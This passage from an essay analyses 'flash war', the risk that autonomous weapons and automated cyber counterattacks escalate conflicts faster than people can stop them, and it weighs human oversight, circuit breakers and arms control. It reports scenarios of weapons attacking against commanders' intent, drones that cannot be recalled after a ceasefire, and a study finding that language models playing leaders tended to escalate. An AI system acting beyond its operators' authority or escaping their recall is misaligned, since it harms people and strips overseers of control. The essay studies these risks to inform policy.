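Ammunition and distance also limit a physical exchange. Suppose one side fired one missile in the first round and multiplied its fire by the booksellers' factor of 1.268 each round after that. It would use up a stock of 200 missiles in the 17th round, whereas the price of the book could have kept rising forever. If each round took four and a half minutes, about as long as a HARM flies, 17 rounds would last an hour and a quarter. A commander would have ample time to find out that something was wrong and try to stop it.

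But two hundred missiles could do enough damage to start a war, even if the automated exchange stopped when they ran out. Each round could also be much shorter, because a defensive system might respond as soon as it detects a launch, without waiting for the missile to land. The pace would then depend on radar and software. At close range, there may be little flight time anyway. Velez-Green's second example of a flash war, published in Defense One, involves automatic cyberattacks. Neither flight time nor ammunition limits these, because an attack can arrive almost at once and the attacker can often repeat it easily. That scenario resembles the stock market more closely than any clash of drones or missiles does.

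The last difference is political. A share price is the result of the latest trades, and no one has to approve it. Fighting between machines becomes a war only if governments continue it after they learn of it, and either government may decide that the quarrel isn't worth fighting over. But they would be deciding after people had died, which the booksellers and the exchanges never had to do. Profnath could end the price spiral by changing a number, without any risk that bordeebook would take advantage of the change.

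## Would a fast exchange of fire become a war?

Scharre turned "flash war" from a passing phrase into an argument in *Army of None* (2018). Part III, "Runaway Gun", is about how one armed force can lose control of its own weapons, and Part IV, "Flash War", is about interactions between rival machines. Scharre illustrates the difference with two financial failures, comparing Knight Capital's to a runaway gun and the 2010 crash to a forest fire. A later chapter, "Playing with Fire", discusses autonomous weapons and stability.

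He concludes in Part IV, more cautiously than its title suggests, that a physical war getting out of control in seconds "seems unlikely", because missiles and underwater robots take time to reach their targets. An accident with autonomous weapons would probably unfold over minutes or hours, so people could see it happening and try to limit the damage. But he thinks a "flash cyberwar" is "a real possibility".

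An exchange of fire that takes minutes may still be too fast for a government to control. An operator may need only seconds to notice that a weapon is firing, but someone then has to reach a head of government, explain what is known and get a decision. By then, the machines may have killed enough people to change the decision. In Scharre's physical scenario, machines therefore bring countries close to war, and people then decide to fight it. In his cyber scenario, the machines might do most of the escalating themselves.

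### An arms race in speed

The argument starts with the reasons for building such weapons, which exist long before any crisis. High-frequency traders pay extra to put their computers a few feet closer to the exchange's, because a few microseconds can decide who gets a trade. Once some firms are that fast, their competitors must match them or give up that kind of trading, and no person can take part. Scharre expects similar pressure in war. He quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines "are able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad".

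A good decision can be worse than a bad one if it comes too late. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre gives the example of the American advance on Baghdad in 2003. Bombing had destroyed Iraqi headquarters and radio links, so Iraqi commanders were responding to events that were already over.

Fear can drive this race even if no country has pulled ahead. Countries can count each other's ships and aircraft, but they can't easily tell whose software is better without fighting. A government that guesses wrong may learn of its mistake only by losing, so each government has a reason to automate in case its rival already has.

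In his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author on the early CNAS papers, argued that a government expecting to lose quickly may feel pressure to attack first. The race for faster weapons could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if every weapon worked perfectly.

So far the pressure has been weaker in war than in finance. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that senior American officers generally want a human in the loop, although official policy doesn't require one. He added that armed forces had not widely used the automatic modes of their air and missile defenses in conflict. According to the interviewer Rodriguez's summary, Scharre also rejects the idea of an arms race in AI spending, since AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

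That restraint may not last. An army at peace loses little by keeping people in charge, unlike a slow trading firm, which loses money every day. Keeping people in charge becomes a disadvantage when a war starts or looks likely, and a government that hands over more control to machines then will have little time to test the result.

### Has Scharre changed his mind?

Scharre restated the argument for a wider audience in *A Million Mistakes a Second*, published in Foreign Policy in September 2018. He again warned that conflicts could escape control and wrote that a flash war would be "downright disastrous". He also borrowed the term "battlefield singularity" from Chinese military academics, who use it for a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make decisions.

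His most recent long account is the 80,000 Hours interview, which he recorded in October 2025 and CNAS announced that December. He still presents flash war as a question, asking whether machines could interact so quickly "that they escalate in ways that humans really struggle to control". He expects that kind of warfare to take several decades to arrive, if it comes at all. He was similarly guarded in an interview with ChinaTalk, where he called "hyperwar", another name for war at machine speed, "a possibility certainly".

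His emphasis has changed, though. In the book he mostly describes tense periods of peace in which one incident might start a war. In the interview he spends more time on a large war already under way, with thousands of drones on each side and human commanders watching like coaches on the sideline, and he asks how anyone would end it. His central claim has otherwise changed little since 2018, and he still expects machines to take over fastest in cyberspace.

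### What would have to happen

For an accident to turn into a flash war, several things must go wrong in succession:

1. A weapon attacks something its commanders did not want it to attack.
2. The other side's systems reply automatically.
3. The exchange spreads to units that were not involved.
4. Leaders misread the attack or lose control of their own forces.
5. Neither side stops.

Suppose each of these steps had a 50 percent chance of happening once the one before it had. The chance of all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 33 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a condition affecting every step can greatly change the overall chance. A crisis is one such condition, because it puts forces on alert, encourages commanders to delegate authority and makes leaders more willing to believe that an attack was deliberate.

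Two cases show how the steps might follow one another. In the first, an armed autonomous drone patrols over disputed territory. A similar incident took place in 2013, though the drone was under human control and no shots were fired. China flew the drone over the Senkaku Islands in the East China Sea, which both China and Japan claim, and Japan sent an F-15 fighter to intercept it. The drone left. Japan then announced that it would shoot down drones entering its territory, a more aggressive rule than it applied to crewed aircraft. China replied that it would regard such an attack as an "act of war" and would "strike back".

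The second case comes from Velez-Green's article for Defense One. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defensive software traces the intrusion and attacks A's computers, which is known as hacking back. A's software treats this as an attack and attacks B's computers in return. As the attacks increase, they cross thresholds that allow each program to strike networks it had previously left alone. The conflict could also widen without such thresholds, because new networks would come online to replace disabled ones.

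### How likely is the first shot?

Drones do escape control. In 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout flew 23 miles off course toward the restricted airspace around Washington. In 2017 an Army Shadow flew more than 600 miles after its operators lost control of it, then crashed in a Colorado forest. Neither attacked anyone, and a drone that flies away is much less dangerous than one that opens fire.

A more likely problem is a weapon that follows its instructions when they don't suit the situation. Scharre points out that commanders can tell people to defend themselves but not to start a war. That order is vague, but a sensible officer will know roughly what it means. A drone allowed to fire in self-defense might encounter a situation that meets its conditions for firing, even though no sensible officer would want it to fire.

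Luisa Rodriguez, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, challenged this view of machines. She said that language models can take context into account and that developers could train them to be cautious. Scharre replied, in a discussion of nuclear warning systems, that nobody has training data for a surprise attack and that AI often performs badly in situations unlike those it learned from. His reply also applies to drones, because an encounter between two new weapons in a crisis would be unfamiliar to both sides' software. But Rodriguez's objection weakens the comparison with trading programs that follow one fixed rule.

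*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) examines such crises in the most detail. Nathan Leys, then a law student at Yale, imagined five scenarios based on real crises and on weapons that already existed or had been prototyped. In one, an autonomous American aircraft identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defense system as hostile and fires first. Both weapons are destroyed, so neither country can recover the records that might explain what happened.

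Leys argued that a country may not know when its own weapons would fire first. They might do so because of a glitch, or because their software had adopted a preemptive strategy that commanders never foresaw. He cited AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, whose games against itself struck experts as utterly unlike human play. Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so the example is better evidence that software can surprise people than that it would start a fight.

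He also doubted that experience would make the weapons' interactions much easier to predict. Rival armed forces keep replacing their systems, so lessons from an encounter between two old systems may not apply to their replacements. Aviation differs because engineers can study the same model of aircraft for decades.

An enemy could also provoke the first shot through behavioral hacking. In the 2020 law-journal article *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys imagines a militant group that puts a targeting radar on a school to draw an attack from a Harpy.

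Velez-Green's cyber case could begin without a rare malfunction. Governments break into one another's computers all the time, so one of them would only have to let software retaliate. Scharre reports that the US government recorded more than 70,000 cybersecurity incidents on its systems in 2015. If one in 10,000 had provoked an automatic counterattack, there would have been seven counterattacks that year.

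### Would machines reply, and would the fighting spread?

Countries have often shot down drones without starting a war. Pakistan shot down what it said was an Indian drone over Kashmir, Syria shot down an American one in 2015, and Turkey shot down one that was probably Russian a few months later. Scharre suggests that these incidents stayed small partly because the drones had clearly entered another country's airspace. A country that accepted the loss of a drone over disputed islands could appear to be giving up its claim to them.

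The record is reassuring about the loss of a single drone, but it provides little evidence about automatic replies, because no second machine fired back in any of these incidents. Heather Roff, who researches the ethics of emerging technology, told Scharre in an interview that she worried less about an isolated weapon than about networks of them. She imagined two autonomous patrols on the border between India and Pakistan, each linked to other systems and permitted to escalate in self-defense. She warned that this "could escalate very quickly".

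Her example depends on the rules that link the units. Suppose each unit drawn into the fighting draws in an average of *R* others. If *R* is 0.8, one clash will eventually involve about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 units and then die out. If *R* is 2, the tenth round alone would bring in 1,024 units, if that many were within reach. A small change in which units may support which others could turn a skirmish into a battle, and each side sets only its own rules.

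Distance slows an exchange of fire. Bradford Tousley, who ran the office for weapons and vehicle technology at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre that the stock market was a "great analogy" for complex systems of machines, but he was not worried about a flash war. He said that even a hypersonic weapon might take 20 minutes to travel 700 miles. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare.

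The best-known attempt to play out these dynamics is a wargame that RAND, an American research organization, ran for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players faced a future crisis in East Asia in which autonomous systems were widespread. They could choose how much freedom to give their machines, and some changed the settings to show resolve. The researchers reported that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

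The use of the settings as signals may be the most useful finding, because it suggests a motive for automatic replies unrelated to military efficiency. A government might hand over control to show that it will not back down. The other side would then face a weapon that is more threatening and harder to restrain.

The game is much weaker evidence that machines would escalate. The weapons were imaginary, so people had to decide how the weapons would behave, which is the point in dispute. RAND presented the work as exploratory. One game can reveal a sequence of events that planners had not considered, but not how often it would occur.

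A cyber conflict could also draw in other countries' computers, because attackers often work through hijacked machines. In 2007 more than a million infected computers around the world flooded Estonian websites with traffic. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Software that struck back at the source of that traffic would have hit hijacked machines in many countries.

Robert Work described to Scharre how such a reply might cause deaths. A machine's cyber counterattack could disable a control system and crash an airplane that nobody had decided to shoot down. Work was still willing to let machines make some decisions to counterattack in cyberspace, and believed that safeguards and human oversight could manage the risk. Tousley, who worked several levels below him in the same department, wanted cyber autonomy only for defense.

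Some evidence suggests that the technology can work. In the 2016 final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, seven automated systems found and exploited weaknesses in one another's software while repairing their own. David Brumley, whose company built the winning system, Mayhem, said it was about as good as a competent new graduate in computer security.

But DARPA ran the contest on an isolated network with a custom operating system, and instructed the machines to attack. Finding the source of a real intrusion is a different problem. Velez-Green himself called hacking back "extremely challenging" and noted that it was not US policy. A slow or unreliable trace would stop his feedback loop at the automatic reply, or send that reply to the wrong country.

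### Can leaders treat it as an accident?

Leaders who want to avoid a war can treat an attack by an autonomous weapon as a malfunction. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defense battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet with several politicians on board. Russia says its automatic targeting may have malfunctioned. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty. Nobody can check Russia's story, but a US government that does not want to fight Russia can choose to accept it. Leys argues that the US would then have no one to retaliate against, because no one would be to blame.

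Governments have used a similar excuse for a deliberate act. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it after the United States protested. Scharre told a Carnegie Council audience that China had blamed a low-level person who acted without authorization. The matter ended there, perhaps because of the excuse.

The excuse was easy to accept because nobody had been hurt and the Americans got their drone back. Scharre doubts that it would work after a serious attack. If Japan had blamed Pearl Harbor on a rogue admiral, he argues, the United States would hardly have stayed out of the war. A country that has lost hundreds of people may not believe that software was at fault, or care whether it was.

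A government that wants to test its rival can also order an attack and call it a malfunction. The more often governments do that, the less anyone will believe them when a weapon really has malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) proposes an agreement under which countries would share information about such systems, partly to reduce the risk that accidents lead to escalation.

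Losing a machine is easier to forgive than losing a crew. Leys compares the outcry in the United States when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted response when China seized an American underwater drone that December. In his scenario of a patrol over the South China Sea, an American drone rams a Chinese one that has flown too close to a piloted fighter. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more drones, but neither has lost a pilot.

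He concludes that autonomous weapons may make clashes between patrols "more likely but less dangerous", because leaders will send drones where they would not risk pilots. This lowers the overall risk of war only if the number of clashes grows by a smaller factor than the danger of each one falls. For example, if piloted patrols clash twice a year and each clash has a 1 in 50 chance of leading to war, the yearly risk is about 4 percent. If drones clash 20 times a year and each clash is a fifth as likely to lead to war, the yearly risk is about 8 percent.

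In the Senkaku dispute, Japan was more willing to shoot at a drone than at a piloted aircraft, presumably because nobody would die. But China said it would treat the loss of a drone as an act of war. If each government expected the other to share its view, both might take risks they would have avoided if the aircraft had a pilot.

All these arguments for restraint fail if the machine kills people, and an autonomous weapon cannot be relied on to spare lives for diplomatic reasons. Scharre's patrol scenario is most dangerous when the target is a crewed warship, because it then makes little difference that the attacker was a drone. Casualties do seem to matter a great deal in practice. When Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq in January 2020, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, no Americans died and the United States did not strike back.

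### Why might neither side stop?

Velez-Green thought people might notice a cyber conflict early and still be unable to end it. If one side stops hacking back while the other continues, the side that stops is exposed. Both sides face this risk, so both carry on. He called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

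The description may be too pessimistic. In the table below, the invented numbers show how each combination would turn out for B.

| B's choice | A stops | A continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −15 |
| Continue, if attacking an opponent who has stopped pays | +2 | −10 |
| Continue, if attacking an opponent who has stopped does not pay | −3 | −10 |

If B can gain by attacking after A has stopped, B does better by continuing whether or not A stops, and the situation is a true prisoner's dilemma. But B may have nothing to gain. It may have wanted only to protect its networks, and further attacks may bring sanctions or a real war. B would then prefer to stop if it expected A to stop too. With these numbers, stopping is better if B thinks A is more than 62.5 percent likely to stop.

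Two governments that stumbled into a conflict are probably in the second situation more often than the first. Their problem is lack of trust, which is serious but easier to overcome than a conflict of interest. B can also stop its counterattack and still defend itself by repairing its software, blocking traffic or disconnecting important systems. Velez-Green's dilemma is strongest when hacking back is the only way to hold off the attack, and he gave no reason to think this would usually be the case.

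A government that uses drones and submarines may decide to stop fighting and find that it can't. In Leys's last scenario, the United States and China have destroyed many of each other's communication satellites. Before losing contact, the United States sent autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships. Two weeks later the two countries agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that has not received the order to stop sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans have to admit that they can't recall the rest until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

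People have also fought on in ignorance. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815 because they had not heard that their governments had signed a peace treaty. In Leys's scenario, by contrast, the United States knows the war should be over but cannot credibly promise that its own weapons will obey. The case is a good account of how autonomous weapons could prolong a war, but a weaker example of flash war, since the fatal shot comes two weeks after the fighting began.

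The main objection is that armed forces dislike weapons they cannot control. Leys notes that the Pentagon's programs do not aim to produce a weapon that cannot be recalled. Commanders have selfish reasons for this caution, so it is more dependable than a promise to other countries.

The preference for control is least dependable when an enemy is winning or has cut communications. A navy that expects to lose contact with its submersibles must either let them act alone or leave them useless. Scharre reports that Russia has already jammed the links to American drones in Syria. The preference for control will therefore prevent many careless deployments in peacetime, but a flash war might start in a crisis, when keeping control puts a military at the greatest disadvantage.

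### Has anything like this happened?

No publicly known conflict clearly fits the definition. Leys wrote in 2020 that he knew of no case in which rival autonomous weapons had escalated a crisis by reacting to each other. When Scharre wrote *Army of None*, he knew of no public example of automated hacking back, though he added that secrecy makes it hard to be sure about anything in cyberspace. In the interview of October 2025, he still used the stock market as his example of runaway interaction.

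Scharre watched an experiment at Camp Roberts in California in which researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School flew two teams of ten small drones against each other. A person on each side pressed a button to start, and the drones then maneuvered and fired simulated shots on their own. In the first round, one team led by four hits to two, and then the fight stalled because the drones were identical and ran the same software. The second round was a draw, and the third ended seven to four.

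The fight did not escalate, but it could not have, because neither team could call for reinforcements or attack a new kind of target, and everyone present had agreed to the fight. The experiment shows that automated forces can fight without human direction, but it does not test whether they would start or widen a fight. A useful simulation would have to let them do both.

Tens of thousands of drones are at the front in Ukraine, but Scharre said in 2025 that people were still controlling most of them remotely and that the drones were not really cooperating. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, the two countries in Roff's example, fought for four days and used large numbers of drones. The conflict escalated quickly by ordinary standards, but the governments ordered the main attacks and agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, so it is not an example of machines escalating a conflict faster than people could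 control it.

Studies of language models as national leaders address a different danger. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate. If real leaders relied on such advice, they might be more likely to misread an accident or refuse to back down. But the models were choosing national policies turn by turn, as a president or cabinet would, so we can learn very little from their choices about how an air-defense system would respond to a drone, or whether anyone would have time to ask a leader first.

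## Could people or rules stop it in time?

Scharre's main remedy in his 2016 report is to have a person approve each attack, so that one wrong shot doesn't necessarily lead to others. In accident theory terms, this loosens the coupling between attacks. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a financial market.

He distinguishes three jobs that people do when they use a weapon. They operate it, judge whether an attack is worth the harm it will cause, and act as a "fail-safe" by stepping in when something goes wrong. He expects machines to take over much of the operating, often with better results, and wants people to keep the other two jobs.

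On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters expected to find a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer decided to steer the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing that anyone could identify as a radar. A person can evidently stop an attack within seconds if they have a clear view of the target and a working control.

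In the C-RAM gun system, radars track incoming rockets and shells, a computer aims the gun, and software marks off a zone around each friendly aircraft where the gun will not fire. The operator confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to let the gun fire. Scharre thought the system could in theory work safely without the operator. The Army designed it after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which may explain why it has both the no-fire zones and the operator's check.

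Scharre considers this close to the ideal combination. But if Peter W. Singer is right that the operator has about half a second to object, the automatic no-fire zone probably protects aircraft better than the operator does. The C-RAM is good evidence for having several safeguards, but weaker evidence that a person's judgment adds much at that speed.

### What Petrov knew

Stanislav Petrov's decision on 26 September 1983 is a better example of human judgment. Soviet satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as five missile launches. Petrov, who thought a real attack would involve more missiles, reported a malfunction. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in his place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

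Petrov could catch the error because he knew what a real attack would probably look like, which the warning system did not take into account. He also had a few minutes to think. An operator who sees only the computer's picture of a target and must answer at once has neither advantage.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had passed on the alert, as his orders required. His superiors might also have doubted it. But relations with the United States were very tense, and some Soviet leaders feared that an upcoming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a surprise attack. Soviet leaders could have used the hotline to ask the Pentagon whether it had launched anything. But as Scharre points out, a government that had launched its missiles would hardly admit it, so they would have learned little from a denial.

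In 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and on Russian radar it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Officers brought the nuclear briefcase to President Boris Yeltsin, who discussed a response with his commanders before they learned that the rocket was harmless. Nobody at a lower level had stopped the false alarm, but there was still enough time to correct it.

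### When an operator adds little

An operator who trusts the machine too much may approve whatever it proposes. Army researchers who studied the Patriot crews called this automation bias, an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

Suppose a faulty weapon keeps proposing wrong attacks, and the operator has a chance *q* of refusing each one and then shutting the weapon down. On average, the operator will approve (1 − *q*) ÷ *q* wrong attacks before refusing one. That is one attack if *q* is 50 percent, nine if it is 10 percent, and 99 if it is 1 percent. The protection therefore depends heavily on the operator's skepticism, even though the weapon's design and official category stay the same.

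The formula assumes that *q* never changes, but an operator who learns that the last shot hit a friendly aircraft will be far more suspicious of the next request, while one who hears nothing may grow more trusting. Scharre recommends training that makes operators exercise judgment and a culture that holds them responsible. Horowitz likewise argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that psychology and organizational behavior will shape how people use military AI more than the technology will.

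People can also do harm by taking control. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was flying normally, and within 11 seconds the pilots had worked out that they had lost their airspeed readings. They then made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. A commander could make a similar mistake by switching off a working missile defense during a real attack.

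Scharre's argument for combining people with machines relies partly on chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. A year later he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player works with a program. The program prevents blunders, and the person sets the strategy and chooses the move. In 2016 Scharre wrote that such teams, often called centaurs, played better than people or programs alone.

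He conceded in a footnote that this was untrue of fast games, where a person with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move adds nothing and may introduce errors. He compared this to defending against a barrage of missiles. He also expected people to need more time to be useful as programs improved, until they would add nothing however long they had. His source was a 2013 blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, who had already written in its title that the turning point "may be approaching".

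That prediction has held up better than the claim about centaurs. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess and beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest programs. Chess programs have improved greatly since. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult programs. Nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws, so human ideas seldom decide them. A centaur today probably has little or no advantage over a good program, even in a slow game.

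There is still a case for human approval, but it needs a better example than chess. A chess program has complete information about the board and an exact definition of winning. A weapon's software may have false data, and may lack information about whether its government wants a fight at all. People are most useful when they know something relevant that the software lacks, as Petrov did, and least useful in narrow, fast tasks such as shooting down a rocket.

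### When the weapon loses contact

An operator can approve attacks only while the communications link works, and an enemy will try to jam it. Scharre describes three ways to program a drone in case the link fails.

| Setting | What it may attack without contact | How it may defend itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets that a person approved beforehand | Jamming and other non-lethal means | An enemy can destroy it without facing return fire |
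| Fail-dangerous | Only targets that a person approved beforehand | Limited, proportional lethal force | It may kill people after mistaking something harmless for an attack |
| Fail-deadly | New targets that nobody has approved | Lethal force | It may keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition |

Scharre thought the fail-dangerous setting might be justified, but doubted that armed forces needed drones that could choose new targets after losing contact. A controller in a nearby aircraft could instead approve attacks over a short-range link that resists jamming. He acknowledged that a fail-deadly weapon might sometimes pose less risk to friendly troops overall.

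Even the fail-safe setting isn't entirely safe, because the drone can still carry out an attack that someone approved earlier. If the two governments have agreed to a ceasefire since then, the attack may break it. An expiry time on each approval would reduce this danger.

The fail-deadly setting lets an enemy decide when to remove human control, because jamming the link cuts off the only person who could restrain the weapon. A government might publicize the setting to discourage jamming, but interference can also be accidental or come from a third country.

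Fail-dangerous drones could produce a small flash war. If two of them meet over disputed water and one mistakenly detects an attack, it fires in self-defense. The other is now really under attack and fires back. A fail-safe drone would end the exchange by not firing back, but it would be destroyed. Since it has no crew, that loss seems acceptable on a peacetime patrol, though probably not during a war.

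### Rules of the road

Human control is much more effective if both sides adopt it, because careful operators on one side cannot always stop an exchange. In the earlier example, each unit drawn into the fighting draws in two others. If those two are always on the opposing side, and operators on both sides approve only 40 percent of the replies their machines propose, each unit draws in an average of 0.8 others and the clash dies out. If only one side has operators, the fighting grows by a factor of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 every two rounds. That side would have to refuse more than three-quarters of its machines' proposed replies to stop the fighting alone.

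Scharre ended the 2016 report by calling for international "rules of the road" for autonomous weapons. He noted that countries had cooperated before to limit weapons they considered destabilizing, such as missile defenses and weapons in space. He did not draft any rules or explain who would enforce them.

He and Horowitz went further in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which proposes confidence-building measures. These are steps that rivals take to avoid a war neither wants, such as setting up hotlines or notifying each other of military activities. The most relevant proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", based on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to restrict dangerous maneuvers by their ships.

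Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that countries would follow without a court or inspector to enforce them. Each country would comply out of self-interest, as drivers keep to one side of the road to avoid a collision. They also wanted rules about outward behavior, because a rival can watch what a drone does even if it can't read the drone's code.

One option is a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous weapons fire only if fired on first. No exchange would begin if every country followed this rule and no weapon made a mistake. But suppose drones from two countries meet one-on-one 1,000 times a year, and each drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance per meeting of wrongly detecting an attack. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. If a drone fires because of a false alarm, the rule lets the other fire back, and both can then keep firing. The rule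 would be safer if it also limited how often a drone could return fire without asking a person.

CNAS also suggested marking drones to show how autonomous they are, and keeping autonomous weapons out of some areas. But a country could mark its drones falsely. The most dangerous areas are also often ones that two countries claim, and a government may fear that keeping its drones out would weaken its claim.

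Such agreements have a mixed record in tense periods. China and the United States signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft, but the incidents continued. China and India had agreements about their disputed border and still clashed there in 2020. However, both sides generally kept their agreement to avoid firearms, which CNAS thinks probably reduced the number of deaths.

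Rules about submarines were less successful. The old law of naval warfare required a submarine to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed it to attack, and countries abandoned the rule in the First World War. A rule that autonomous weapons may only return fire could collapse for the same reason if the first shot usually destroys its target. A country with many cheap drones could lose one and still keep the rule, but a country with a few expensive ones might not trust its rival enough to wait.

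Existing agreements also leave gaps. On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone over the Black Sea, then struck it, and the drone was lost. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) argues that the fighter's maneuvers would have broken the Incidents at Sea agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. His longer study, published by CNAS (2024), recommends confidence-building measures for drones in the air and at sea in the Indo-Pacific.

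CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, also ran a wargame on the subject. According to Breaking Defense, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their drones even if China refused to join or broke its word. Adopting rules on those terms largely avoids the problem of trust and can prevent some accidents, although it cannot stop the other side's machines from starting an exchange.

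Work on these measures is still at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. After a workshop held under the grant, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than on all previous days combined.

### Could anyone check the software?

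Arms control would go beyond confidence-building by forbidding certain weapons or uses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) think a ban on all military AI is probably impossible because the technology has many civilian uses and "AI" is hard to define. They think narrower limits might work if the rules are simple and countries can tell whether others are obeying them.

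Checking is especially hard with software. An autonomous missile can look exactly like one that needs human approval. Inspectors could examine its code, but the owner could install different code after they left. A country may also refuse inspections because they could reveal its weapons' weaknesses. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) finds this conflict between transparency and security in every agreement that includes monitoring.

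Scharre and Lamberth suggest regulating features that are easier to observe. Countries worried about swarms of small autonomous drones, for example, could ban all small armed drones, including those under human control. This would make cheating easier to detect, but armed forces would have to give up a useful weapon to get rid of a dangerous version of it.

In wartime, they argue, countries keep to such agreements mainly for fear that the enemy will retaliate. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake, and Britain retaliated in kind. This precedent is troubling for autonomous weapons because fear of retaliation, though it can discourage deliberate violations, cannot prevent a malfunction, and an automatic reply to a malfunction might start a flash war.

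More recently, 128 countries reached consensus in Geneva on a broader but weaker measure, a non-binding framework for regulating these weapons, according to *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. A government that disregarded the framework in a crisis would face criticism but no legal penalty.

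### A circuit breaker for both armies

*Preventing a flash war*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes copying the stock market's remedy more directly, with treaties that require an automatic circuit breaker in every military AI system. In it, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton argue that human oversight "may only delay rather than prevent" escalation, because commanders with minutes to respond will tend to accept the machine's advice.

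The breaker would depend on an "escalation metric", which might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and the AI systems that advise commanders would pause or scale back their attacks. Surveillance would continue so commanders could see what was happening.

The three writers acknowledge that nobody controls both armies the way an exchange controls its traders. Each country's systems would have to calculate the metric from their own sensor data and then stop themselves. If the two sides' figures differed, one army might pause while the other kept attacking.

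For enforcement, they point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. Its inspectors can look for banned chemicals and the equipment to make them. But a circuit breaker would be software, which a government could remove overnight when war seemed likely.

The writers also admit that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the breaker, or might trigger it on purpose to freeze the defender's autonomous weapons before sending in troops and crewed tanks. They suggest better metrics and an allowance for proportionate defense, and they accept that defenders might suffer some short-term defeats. But their examples of a crisis are Russian tanks entering the Suwalki Gap, a strip of NATO territory near the Polish-Lithuanian border, and Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan. A government facing either would be very unlikely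 to leave its defenses paused and trust the invader to do the same.

A country could adopt a more modest version without a treaty by limiting how many shots each weapon may fire before a person renews its permission. In the earlier example of fifty drones with four missiles each, a limit of one shot per drone would cut the maximum wrong strikes from 200 to 50. The country would lose some firepower whenever its links were jammed, so it might raise the limit in wartime. A rival couldn't verify the limit, but the limit would reduce the damage from a malfunction even if the rival had no similar limit.

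## How did arms control specialists take up the idea?

Arms control specialists took up the phrase "flash war" less readily than the argument about machines reacting to one another. Some learned of the danger from CNAS, while others had been writing about it for years and cited CNAS only on narrower points.

### The Geneva meetings

Representatives of 90 countries attended the CCW meeting of April 2015, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015). Most of the debate was about law and responsibility, but the program also included strategic stability, a Cold War term for a situation in which rivals have little reason to strike first or to race for new weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers, Michael Horowitz was on a panel on 16 April with Jean-Marc Rickli of King's College London, whose subject was stability and non-state groups. In their primer for delegates,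 *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler also raised the question of stability, since several countries might pursue the weapons.

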